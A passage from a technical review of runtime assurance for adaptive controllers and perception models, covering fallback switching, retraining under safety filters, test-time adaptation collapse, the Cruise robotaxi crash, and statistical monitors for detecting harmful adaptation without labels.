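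A *minimum dwell time*, the shortest period for which a controller must stay active, solves the problem in this example. If either controller always stays active for two steps, the state reaches zero. For realistic controllers, the usual tool is a Lyapunov function for each one, which acts like a measure of energy. Jäger and colleagues give two standard ways to guarantee stability: proving that the active controller's energy decreases at each switch, or imposing a dwell time long enough for the energy to dissipate.

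This kind of instability doesn't invalidate the safety proof, but the plant may never settle and may spend much of its time near the edge of the recoverable region, where a model error is most dangerous.

The dwell time should apply only to the fallback, because the fallback can safely stay in control indefinitely. If the adapting component also had a dwell time, the monitor couldn't switch to the fallback until that time had passed, even if the forward switching condition was met.

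In Jäger and colleagues' design, the monitor returns control when V(x) ≤ αc, rather than after a fixed dwell time. The region V ≤ c is an ellipsoid in which the fallback provably converges to the path, and α is a fraction below 1. The robot must therefore be well inside the ellipsoid before the learned controller drives again, and the gap between the two boundaries prevents chattering. They also argue that any pattern of switching is stable inside the ellipsoid because V is a common Lyapunov function. This would require V to decrease under every controller, but they prove that only for the fallbacks, so safety under the learned controller still depends on the forward test.

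### Penalties and substitutes

Neural Simplex never trains the network on the fallback's commands, though they would be an obvious choice because they are known to be safe and the plant carried them out. Phan and colleagues tested training on these commands with an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart.

In one version, the fallback's command replaced each unrecoverable command on the plant and in the training data. In the other, the network's unrecoverable command went into the training data with a penalty, and the fallback then brought the run to a safe end. The team trained controllers for one million steps with two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and tested them from the same 1,000 random starting states. A test run ended at the first unrecoverable command or after 500 steps.

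With both algorithms, the controllers that had learned from the substitutes issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while those that had learned from penalties never did. Replacing the bad commands with random recoverable ones instead of the fallback's also led to failure in every run.

The likely reason is that the training data leave out the network's mistakes. If the network outputs a leftward push near the edge of the region and the fallback pushes the cart right instead, the substituted sample records that pushing right worked, but not that pushing left was a mistake. The penalty adds this information, and the simulator lets the network learn from the mistake without actually pushing the cart left.

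### Results from retraining in operation

To test retraining, the team deliberately undertrained a pendulum controller, which failed 976 of 1,000 test runs. They then ran it with the fallback from 2,000 other starting states. The fallback took over in 28 of those runs, for a total of 4,477 steps. The controller was updated once per step, or about 160 times per affected run. Only one takeover happened in the second thousand runs. Afterwards, the controller passed all 1,000 test runs without the fallback.

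The rover was a harder case. It had to reach a target among 12 obstacles using 32 distance sensors, and its network had already trained for five million steps. Of the 10,000 runs with the fallback, 456 involved a handover, and these produced about 71,000 updates. The team then tested the versions of the network without the fallback, again from 1,000 starting states.

| Version of the rover's network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
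|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of initial training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining helped far more than extra initial training with over 40 times as many updates. Phan and colleagues attribute this to retraining's concentration on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes, whereas initial training starts from random states. However, the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the figures don't show how well the improvement would carry over to new surroundings. Eight failures also remained, so the rover still needs its fallback.

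The third system was a simulated artificial pancreas that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller can't take back an overdose of insulin, so the fallback turns the pump off. It has to do this early enough that the insulin already in the body won't push blood glucose below 4 mmol/L.

The initial network, again deliberately undertrained, failed all 1,000 test runs. In operation, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600, and the retrained network passed every test. (The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to square with 250 runs that each should have produced at least one. The speed of learning in this case is therefore uncertain.)

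### Learning to depend on the filter

A controller that learns with a safety filter can come to rely on it. If the filter replaces a reckless command with a safe one, but the training data record the reckless command alongside the good outcome, the learning algorithm attributes that outcome to the reckless command. Unless an intervention lowers the reward, training does not discourage the controller from issuing commands that trigger the filter.

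Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, using 880 controllers trained in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained ten controllers per setting, each with a different random seed, and tested them with the filter on and off. A large drop in success with the filter off indicates dependence on it.

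These docking results are for one learning algorithm, PPO, and one type of filter, which simulates a backup controller to determine when to intervene.

| Task and training method | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty for interventions | 50% | 44% |
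| 3D docking, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, controllers succeeded every time with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the filter, that this depends partly on the random seed, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely without ruling it out. The best controllers overall came from training without the filter but with a penalty for actual safety violations. Training without the filter is acceptable in a simulator, but a component learning on a real road needs the filter, and for such cases they recommend combining it with a penalty. They describe the Neural Simplex method as a further option but did not test it.

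Dependence doesn't affect the safety proof, but it causes more handovers, and each one relies on the proof's premises. It also matters if an assurance case counts the component's own good behaviour as a second layer of protection. Evidence for that layer would have to come from tests with the filter off, and the results soon go out of date as the component adapts.

Some designers treat reliance on the filter as a benefit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command, since fewer commands mean less communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait on a cart-pole task fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds. A reliable filter lets a controller wait longer between commands, but only while the filter remains in place.

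### Learning while in control

Neural Simplex updates its network only after a handover. Another group, which includes Simplex co-inventor Lui Sha, lets the network learn all the time, including while it is in control.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these designs. It defines a safe envelope V(s) ≤ 1, where V is a quadratic function of the state s. When V reaches a threshold below 1, the fallback takes over, steers towards a target closer to the centre of the envelope for a set number of steps, and then hands control back to the learned component.

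The dwell time comes from the proof. Under the fallback, a measure E of the distance to its target shrinks by at least a factor β at each step, so it falls from E₀ to δ within

τ ≥ ln(δ/E₀) / ln β

steps, rounded up. With β = 0.8, for example, cutting E to a tenth of its starting value takes 11 steps. A longer dwell time leaves more room for the network's next mistake and also produces more safe examples for it to learn from.

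These examples are the fallback's own commands, which replace the network's in the training data. This practice failed completely in Phan and colleagues' pendulum test, but Cao and colleagues report fast and stable learning with it. Two differences in their setup may explain this. Their network only adds a correction to a fixed physics-based controller, and it receives a safety signal at every step because its reward is higher the closer the next state is to the centre of the envelope. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

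Cao and colleagues tested the design on a real four-legged robot whose network had trained in a simulator at a different walking speed. Neither the original network nor one that kept learning without a fallback could reliably keep the robot within its limits. With the fallback, the robot stayed within them from the first 15-second episode. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of learning, the team turned off the fallback for an episode and the robot still walked safely. This is encouraging, but one demonstration is much weaker evidence than 1,000 test runs that the network can keep the robot safe on its own.

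*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on simulated rough ground with trees, rocks and four waypoints. After 1,500 learning episodes, the robot hit an obstacle. After 4,500, it finished the course in 45.4 seconds, compared with 59.3 seconds for the fallback alone, which also used 31% more energy. The collision doesn't contradict the safety proof, because the certified limits cover only the robot's forward speed and body height, which help keep it from falling over but don't prevent collisions.

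In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) added unexpected ice to the simulated course and compared several designs. A robot with conventional runtime assurance fell after two waypoints, and one with Neural Simplex collided after two. Their own design finished in 45.3 seconds, and its fallback alone finished in 55.5 seconds. The comparison gives only one outcome per design and comes from the team whose design won, but the failures fit the earlier example of brakes on a wet road.

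The fallback that coped with the ice computes a new control law each time it takes over, by updating its physical model from the latest sensor readings and solving a set of matrix inequalities. Only the procedure for computing the law is frozen, so an assurance case has to cover the solver as well. Cao and colleagues found that a MATLAB solver gave more reliable solutions than a Python one, but they used the Python solver on their robot because the MATLAB one would have added delays. Mao and colleagues later provided a faster solver written in C.

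The proof also assumes a bound on the difference between the model and the real plant. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may fail in conditions such as snow squalls, and add a mechanism that estimates the mismatch and tries to compensate for it. They report that a real robot using the design withstood combinations of kicks, sideways pushes, a computing fault and a weight of about 4 pounds dropped on its back.

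As written, the switching rule in the two later designs activates the fallback only when the state crosses from an inner region to an outer one, and it returns control to the network after a set time. If the robot were still in the outer region then, the network would take over and no new crossing would occur to trigger the fallback. The proof rules this out while the bound on model error holds. Checking the state before returning control would protect against this if the bound failed.

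### The missing reward in unsupervised adaptation

In all of these designs, the learner gets a signal when it makes a mistake, so time under the fallback produces labelled mistakes it can learn from. In Neural Simplex, much of that signal comes from the recoverable region, because the monitor can classify any proposed command as recoverable or not, even one that the plant never carries out. The rest of the reward comes from measured quantities such as distance to a target or glucose level.

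A lane detector that adapts by minimising entropy has no such labels. If the source model took over, the adapted model would still be minimising entropy as it updated in shadow mode, so the collapsed fog classifier would get no signal that it was wrong, however long it stayed there. Simulating the next T steps wouldn't help either, because a model of how a car moves can't be used to check whether an image was interpreted correctly.

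Freezing the adapted model during fallback would prevent further damage but wouldn't repair it. Resetting it to the source model would undo the damage, but the model would then start adapting to the same fog again, probably with the same result. To justify handing control back, the monitor needs evidence, obtained without labels, that the adapted model is now more accurate on the images than the source model.

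## Whether the original model is a safe fallback for perception

Going back to the source model changes how the next image is interpreted but not the car's physical state, so the safety proof for controllers doesn't apply directly.

The control argument fails for perception even if the safe region is defined as the set of images that the source model classifies correctly. Checking whether an image is in that set requires its label, which nobody has. The source model also can't keep the next image in the set, because the weather and the road determine what the camera records. A correct answer on one frame therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next, so the inductive step fails.

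There is still a case for the source model, because it is the only version that anyone has tested and going back to it removes every error that adaptation has added. But those tests took place before deployment, on data like the model's training data. Schirmer and colleagues write Rₖ(p) for the expected loss of model p on the data arriving at step k. In this notation, the tests estimate R₀(p₀), the source model's loss at step 0. Whether to switch depends on Rₖ(p₀) and Rₖ(pₖ), the losses of the source and adapted models on current data, which the tests did not measure.

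Schirmer and colleagues use a monitor that compares the adapted models' average loss so far with R₀(p₀), the source model's expected loss on its original data, plus a tolerance. An alarm means that the adapted models are doing worse than the source model did on that data, but the source model could be doing even worse on the new data. They treat adaptation as temporary and respond to an alarm by taking the model offline and retraining it.

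### Four cases

For any one image, each model is either right or wrong.

| Source model | Adapted model | Effect of switching to the source model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None |
| Right | Wrong | Corrects an error |
| Wrong | Right | Introduces an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The answer stays wrong, though the error may differ |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on replacing an old model with a new one, calls the second row a negative flip and the third a positive flip. If n is the share of images with negative flips and p the share with positive flips, then

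adapted accuracy = source accuracy + p − n,

so switching permanently to the source model changes accuracy by n − p.

Suppose the source model is right on 34% of images and the adapted model on 51%. Both could be right on 28% of images, only the source model on 6% (negative flips), only the adapted model on 23% (positive flips), and neither on 43%. Switching to the source model for every image would then lower accuracy by 17 percentage points. A perfect monitor, which switched only on the negative flips, would raise it by 6 points. No monitor can raise accuracy by more than the source model's own accuracy, because switching helps only on images that the source model gets right.

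Switching to the source model whenever the two models disagree gives the same answers as running the source model all the time, since the two agree on every other image. The monitor needs evidence about which model is wrong. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) even treats disagreement as a sign that the data have moved away from the source model's training data, and its method protects what the adapted model has learned more strongly as disagreement grows.

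The table also counts all errors equally. Mistaking a van for a lorry and mistaking it for empty road both fall in the last row, so switching to the original model in those cases could greatly affect safety without changing accuracy.

### Source and adapted models on long streams

Which case is most common depends on how long adaptation has run and how severe the shift is. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark to test this, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run contains 7.5 million images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every image has two overlapping artificial corruptions, with one fading across successive images as the other grows. CCC uses mixtures chosen to keep the accuracy of the source model, a standard network called ResNet-50, about the same throughout a run. A fall in the adapted model's accuracy therefore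 comes from the adaptation and not from harder images.

There are three levels of difficulty, on which the source model scored 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%. With the entropy minimisation of *Tent*, accuracy averaged 3.9%, 1.4% and 0.5%. All but one of the published methods that the team tested eventually dropped below the source model. (Press and colleagues call any such drop a collapse, which is a broader use of the word than predicting only a few classes.)

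The problem did not show up in shorter tests. On a benchmark one tenth as long as CCC, the source model scored 18.0% and ETA, a method that skips unreliable and repetitive images, scored 43.8%. On the middle level of CCC, ETA scored 1.1%. At 64 images per update, a full CCC run is about 117,000 updates, which the lane detector makes in 65 minutes. The comparison is rough because the lane detector uses a single image per update, but it suggests that what this literature calls a long run may correspond to about an hour of driving.

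Newer methods hold up better. Lim and colleagues reran many of them on CCC, and these are some of their average accuracies.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA (ETA plus a penalty for moving far from the source weights) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ROID (blends its weights with the source model's) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
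| ROID with a full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with partial resets when predictions concentrate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

With the method in the last row, reverting to the source model would lower accuracy by 17 to 26 points at every level. With ETA on the hard level, reverting would raise the number of correct answers, but only from about 3 to about 13 per thousand.

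The source model scores only 1.3% on the hard level because Press and colleagues designed it to be that difficult, so the figure is not an estimate of how a car's perception would do in real fog. The same network scores 76% on undamaged images. Results also vary a lot between implementations. EATA scored 8.7% on the hard level in the 2023 tests, above the source model, but 0.8% in the 2026 tests, below it.

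The best evidence in favour of the source model comes from a milder shift. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated several standard test sequences 20 times. In one of them, DomainNet-126, a model trained on real photographs is tested on other kinds of picture. The source model scored 54.7% and *Tent* 18.4%, so reverting would have recovered 36 points but still left 45% of the answers wrong.

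Four of the methods that Sójka and colleagues tested learn from a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the adapting model's own past weights. On the long sequences, these methods fell at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases. Freezing the teacher at the source weights reduced this to three. The source model then guides learning, which can work even when it would be a poor replacement for the adapting model. But freezing the teacher also loses some of the benefit of adaptation. CoTTA's accuracy on repeated ImageNet corruptions dropped from 52.8% to 35.4%, compared with 18.0% for the source model.

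CoTTA scored 52.8%, the highest of any method on that sequence. But its negative flips increased steadily with each repetition, meaning that it got more and more of the images wrong that the source model gets right. This loss can go unnoticed for a long time when the average is so far above the source model's. Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA would eventually fail on a long enough sequence.

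### Where the source model does better

Adaptation can also do harm within minutes when conditions are nearly normal. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared a source model with three adaptation methods under 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. *Tent* was 13.3 points better than the source model on average and 24.9 points better at the highest severity. But each method did worse than the source model in six or seven of the 75 conditions, all of them mild, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The study used small images in ten classes, and its longest stream had only 256 updates, so the lack of any collapse in that stream is weak evidence about longer streams.

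The source model therefore looks safest as a fallback when the shift is slight, but in that case the car may not have needed to adapt at all. After a severe shift, the source model may be more accurate than a collapsed adapted model and still be wrong most of the time. A monitor that compares the two models can establish which is better, but an assurance case must also show that the better one is good enough to drive with.

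The source model's confidence is only a partial guide to its reliability. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that weakens the pull towards the source weights as the source model's predictions become more spread out. The method's reliability score runs from 0, for a prediction spread evenly over all classes, to 1, for complete certainty. On the hard level of CCC, the source model was right on about 1.3% of images, yet the score still averaged about 0.27. The paper acknowledges that a confidently wrong source model would count as reliable.

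Resetting to the source model and then adapting again can help even when the source model's own predictions are poor. In the table above, full resets raised ROID's hard-level accuracy from 12.5% to 15.4%, although the source model scores 1.3%. The reset clears out old errors, and the next few hundred updates improve accuracy. However, results with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, show that resets don't help reliably. Lim and colleagues found that partial resets raised ROID's hard-level accuracy from 14.3% to 28.1%, while *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, which used its own sample of the benchmark, reports a drop from 24.0% to 16.0% for the same combination.

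A better fallback of the same kind keeps the source weights but recalculates the mean and spread in the normalisation layers for each batch. Nothing carries over to the next batch, so errors can't build up. In tests by Press and colleagues, it beat the source model on all three levels of CCC, scoring 42.6%, 27.9% and 6.8%. It also accounted for most of the benefit in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, with an average gain of 12.2 points against 13.3 for *Tent*. However, it needs enough images in each batch. With batches of ten, Sójka and colleagues measured 49.6% on DomainNet-126, below the source model's 54.7%. Its predictions also still have no guarantee of being right.

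### Prediction, person or manoeuvre

The source model's prediction is the easiest fallback to provide. For a detector that adapts only its normalisation layers, storing the original takes little memory. Running both models on every frame so that a monitor can compare them is harder, because both have to finish before the next frame arrives. The hardest part is getting evidence that the source model is accurate enough under the shift in question. For fog, developers can label foggy images and test the model on them, although with plenty of labelled images they could also have trained on them. No such evidence exists for a shift that nobody foresaw.

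**Abstention** means that the model gives no answer and something else, usually a person, has to manage without one. In the tumour example, a hospital could stop using the detector and have pathologists examine every sample. The pathologists would have to do the work the detector was meant to save, and patients would wait longer, but the sample doesn't change during the delay. The person taking over also needs the original image, because a display of the failed model's conclusions would pass on its errors.

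A moving car can't wait like that. If a remote operator takes five seconds to connect, a car at 10 m/s travels 50 m in that time, and the operator still has to work out what is happening. The rover in the earlier example needed only 14.3 m to stop on a dry road. Unless an attentive driver is already in the seat, handing over to a person requires another fallback that keeps the car safe in the meantime.

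**A minimal-risk manoeuvre** acts on the car, so the control argument applies again. If the monitor can measure speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle without the failed model, for example with wheel sensors and a separate radar, engineers can compute the states from which braking will work. None of the information the manoeuvre needs can come from the failed model. Braking in a straight line needs little information, but pulling over to the kerb requires the position of the lane, which a car doesn't have if its lane detector has just failed.

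Stopping also has risks, because a stationary car blocks traffic and other vehicles may run into it. A monitor with frequent false alarms would therefore create a hazard of its own. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the "minimal risk condition" such a manoeuvre is supposed to reach is, despite its name, only a stable stopped condition and does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk.

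### The Cruise collision

Koopman studied a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The robotaxi company Cruise and its parent, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Koopman combined the timelines from the two investigations.

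A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. The fallback determined what the car did next, and the times given here are counted from the second impact.

- At 1.78 seconds the car had stopped, with the pedestrian underneath it.
- At 1.83 seconds it set off again to pull over. It had classified the collision as a side impact, and its safety design called for it to get out of the way.
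- Within five seconds remote staff had a connection, but the car was already dragging her.
- At 8.8 seconds it came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Koopman's reconstruction doesn't involve a model that adapted in service, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The pullover began as designed, but it was dangerous because a person was under the car. The car had already stopped when the manoeuvre began, and the safe action was to stay still. Pulling over may well be sensible after a minor side impact, since it clears the lane.

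In controller terms, the pullover's recoverable region excluded any state with a person under or close to the car. The monitor had to establish that the car was inside this region using the same perception that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified them.

The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's body and the car detected that its movement was abnormal. That check did not depend on understanding the scene, so it limited the harm even though the system never recognised that anyone was there.

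Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. He says a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. He speculates that pressure over earlier incidents, in which stopped Cruise cars had blocked streets, influenced the decision to move at once. He advises readers to assume that both reports he worked from present events as favourably to Cruise as possible. Cruise later admitted giving a federal safety agency a false report about the crash, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The basic sequence, in which the car stopped and then moved off, is not in dispute.

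Staying still isn't always safe either, because a car stopped on a railway crossing has to move. A monitor that replaces doubtful perception with a manoeuvre therefore needs at least two tests, one for whether to stop trusting the model and one for which action is safe from the current state. If both tests use the failed model's output, the second can lead to the wrong action even when the first has worked.

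## Detecting harmful adaptation without labels

A perception monitor must estimate how often the adapted model is wrong using only the unlabelled images, the models' outputs and any data that engineers stored before deployment. Schirmer and colleagues derive an alarm from these sources, and its statistical guarantee makes it the obvious candidate for a forward switching condition.

### A lower bound on the error rate

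The method extends one by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, for a fixed model whose correct labels arrive after each prediction. If the loss is the error rate, the adapted models' average error over the first t batches is

R̄ₜ = (1/t) Σ Rₖ(pₖ), summed over k = 1 to t.

At every step, the monitor tests the hypothesis that R̄ₜ ≤ R₀(p₀) + ε, where R₀(p₀) is the source model's error rate on its original data and ε is a tolerance, usually five percentage points in the experiments. The monitor uses 1,000 labelled source images, kept for this purpose, to compute an upper bound U on R₀(p₀). It also computes a lower bound Lₜ on R̄ₜ, and it raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

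An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single look at the data, but a monitor checks the data after every batch. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable. Lₜ therefore comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. Schirmer and colleagues allow the sequence to fail with probability 0.175 and U with probability 0.025, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.2, however long the stream.

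Without labels, the monitor replaces errors with a proxy, the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its largest class probability. It flags an image if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold λ. The error rate then splits into three parts:

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

In service, the monitor can observe only the share of images flagged. For the share flagged but classified correctly, it uses the value measured on the labelled source images. It drops the last term, the share misclassified but not flagged, so the result is an estimated lower bound on the error rate. If the source model flagged 5% of the stored images despite classifying them correctly, and the adapted model now flags 40% of incoming images, the error rate should be at least 35%.

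This bound assumes that, on average over the stream, the share of predictions that are flagged but correct exceeds its value on the source data by no more than the share that are wrong but not flagged.

The threshold has to change as the model adapts, because entropy minimisation lowers uncertainty whether or not the answers improve. After each update, the monitor runs the new model on the stored images and chooses the λ that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This adds 1,000 predictions per update, which the lane detector can't complete between two frames. At one stored image per frame, a full recalibration would take 33 seconds, and the model would be updated 1,000 times in that time. Schirmer and colleagues suggest recalibrating less often. They also found that 100 stored images worked nearly as well as 1,000, apart from a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

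### Tests of the alarm

The main tests covered four adaptation methods and three datasets. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially corrupted photographs, the alarm went off after fewer than 25 batches for every method. It also detected the rise in errors when a model trained on American school portraits from 1930 to 1969 classified later ones. It did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance.

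With 32 images per batch, 25 batches contain 800 images. A camera at 30 frames a second takes about 27 seconds to record that many, and a car at 10 m/s travels about 267 m in that time.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested gradually increasing noise. The label-free bound stayed close to the bound computed with the true labels, so the lack of labels added little delay. A simpler monitor that used average uncertainty as the error rate missed the problem in all but one case.

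To test for collapse, the team ran *Tent* with a learning rate of 0.1 on mildly noisy images. Within a few updates the model assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. For this test, the team set the tolerance to 20 points instead of five so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm.

A monitor based on the model's own confidence can detect a collapse even when the incoming images have no labels, probably because its threshold is recalibrated on labeled stored images. A collapsed model gives every image the same answer, so it gets nearly all the stored images wrong, and the threshold that best identifies those errors flags almost every image.

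The uncertainty proxy failed for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. They rescale that layer at every step, which makes the uncertainties of different images nearly equal. The bound became too loose, and the alarm did not go off under severe noise. Measuring an image's distance from the nearest class centre worked better, but the team found both the failure and the remedy using labelled data.

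### False alarms and missed detections

Schirmer and colleagues limit false alarms because needless retraining is expensive. In a safety case, leaving a failing model in control is the more serious error. Their method does not limit that error, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy their guarantee.

A safety case would reverse the test and let the adapted model keep authority only while an *upper* bound on its error rate stayed below the limit. Dropping the flagged-but-right term from the equation above gives such a bound:

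error rate ≤ share flagged + share unflagged but wrong.

The last term is the share of confident mistakes on current images. The source data are a poor guide to it, because entropy minimisation can produce confident mistakes that the source model never made. Suppose the adapted model is wrong on 60% of foggy images but flags only 5% of them. With the 5% correction from before, the lower bound on its error is zero, so the monitor raises no alarm. The key assumption still holds, because confident mistakes only make it easier to satisfy. Recalibration helps only if the adapted model makes the same kind of confident mistakes on the stored images.

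The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't justify handing control back either, because the error rate can be high even when Lₜ is low. Checking the key assumption also requires labels. Schirmer and colleagues had labels and found that the assumption held in nearly every case after a warm-up period, but a car in unforeseen fog can't repeat the check because it has no labels.

An alarm doesn't show that the source model would now do better, since the limit comes from that model's original data. The monitor can also miss cases where switching to the source model would help. If the source model still has a 10% error rate in mild conditions and the adapted model has a 13% error rate, a 15% limit produces no alarm.

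Running the same monitor on the source model isn't enough to compare it with the adapted model. Under severe noise, the key assumption failed throughout the stream only for the source model, because that model never changes and so never gets a new threshold. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) addresses the comparison directly and seeks guarantees relative to a baseline.

When outcomes are known, it is possible to limit the chance of certifying an unsafe setting, which is the kind of guarantee a safety case needs. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It tests K candidate settings on calibration episodes, each recorded as a success or failure, and certifies only the settings with few enough failures. A setting whose failure rate is above the target has at most a δ/K chance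 of passing, so the chance of certifying any unsafe setting is at most δ.

For a single candidate, 59 episodes without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. But the episodes must come from deployment conditions, and the theorem applies only within one round of adaptation. For a lane detector in fog, someone would have to collect labelled images in that fog, then do so again after the next update.

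### How averaging delays the alarm

The monitored quantity is an average over the whole stream, so a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose an adapted classifier has made 10% errors for T steps and then collapses to one of 1,000 equally common classes, which makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. After n more steps, its average error is

(0.1T + 0.999n) / (T + n).

This passes a 15% limit once n > 0.05T/0.849, or about 0.059T. A partial failure takes longer.

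| Steps before the failure | Steps to pass 15% if error jumps to 99.9% | If it jumps to 40% | If it jumps to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 589 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 108,000 (an hour of lane detection) | 6,361 | 21,600 | 108,000 |

After an hour of good driving, a complete collapse would go unnoticed for 3.5 minutes, or 2.1 km at 10 m/s. A rise to 20% would take another hour to detect.

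These figures leave out the statistical margins. With 1,000 stored images, Schirmer and colleagues' published formula puts U 6.1 percentage points above the measured source error. If that error is also 10%, the average must pass 21.1% instead of 15%, and the delay after a full collapse grows from 0.059T to 0.14T. The confidence sequence adds another margin. The 25-batch result doesn't show this delay because the heavy noise was present from the first batch, so no good record had built up.

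Averaging over only the last W steps removes the dependence on T. With W = 100, the collapse pushes the average past 15% in six steps, however long the car has been driving. But 100 steps give a much rougher estimate than 10,000, and each new window is another chance of a false alarm. Restarting the test has the same drawback. A lane detector that restarted it every 1,000 steps would run 108 tests an hour, and with a false-alarm budget of 0.2 per test, it could average about 22 false alarms an hour. Keeping the hourly total to 0.2 would require a budget of about 0.0019 per test, which again widens the margins.

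Change-detection methods limit how often false alarms happen, rather than the chance that one ever happens. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the mean time before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The method in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) starts a new confidence sequence at every step and declares a change when no single value is consistent with all of them. Its average run length is at least 1/α steps, where α is the error probability of each sequence. At 30 steps a second, α = 0.001 guarantees an average run length of only 33 seconds. Guaranteeing an hour requires an α of about 0.000009.

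In an earlier design, Shekhar and Ramdas compare a confidence sequence running forwards in time with one running backwards, with guarantees on both detection delay and false alarms (*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, 2023). Schirmer and colleagues suggest this line of work as a possible remedy where late detection is worse than a false alarm. A switching rule needs the average time to alarm, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines as the expected wait for an alarm once performance has become unacceptable.

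However, a guarantee on detection delay covers only the quantity that the monitor tracks. If the monitor tracks uncertainty and the model makes its new mistakes confidently, that quantity may not change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a metric poorly matched to the shift may leave a monitor with almost no power, and that nobody knows the direction of future shifts when choosing the metric. Detection time can also depend on the extent of the change. Farran's monitor, which checks predicted probabilities, took substantially longer to detect drift that was only local.

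### Frames that resemble each other

The false-alarm guarantee also assumes independent images, but consecutive frames from a car's camera are almost identical. If the model misreads one foggy scene, it may misread it 30 times in a second. For 900 independent images, a standard 95% bound on the error rate has a margin of about 4 points. If those 900 frames amount to only 30 independent scenes, the margin should be about 22 points. A monitor that uses the 4-point margin anyway can raise alarms that the data don't support.

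*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly dependence in the data can break such a guarantee. Its models forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic 96 steps ahead, and an adapter corrects the forecasts as the true values arrive. A monitor watches the same forecast errors that guide the adapter. In a simulation with no harmful change, the guarantee allowed false alarms in about 3 of 60 runs. False alarms occurred in 2 or 3 runs when the data were independent, but in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, as they do in practice.

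On real data, the monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs that had no added corruption. Feeding the detector only every 96th score reduced the number of runs with alarms from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. A camera monitor could skip frames in the same way, but it would take longer to gather evidence.

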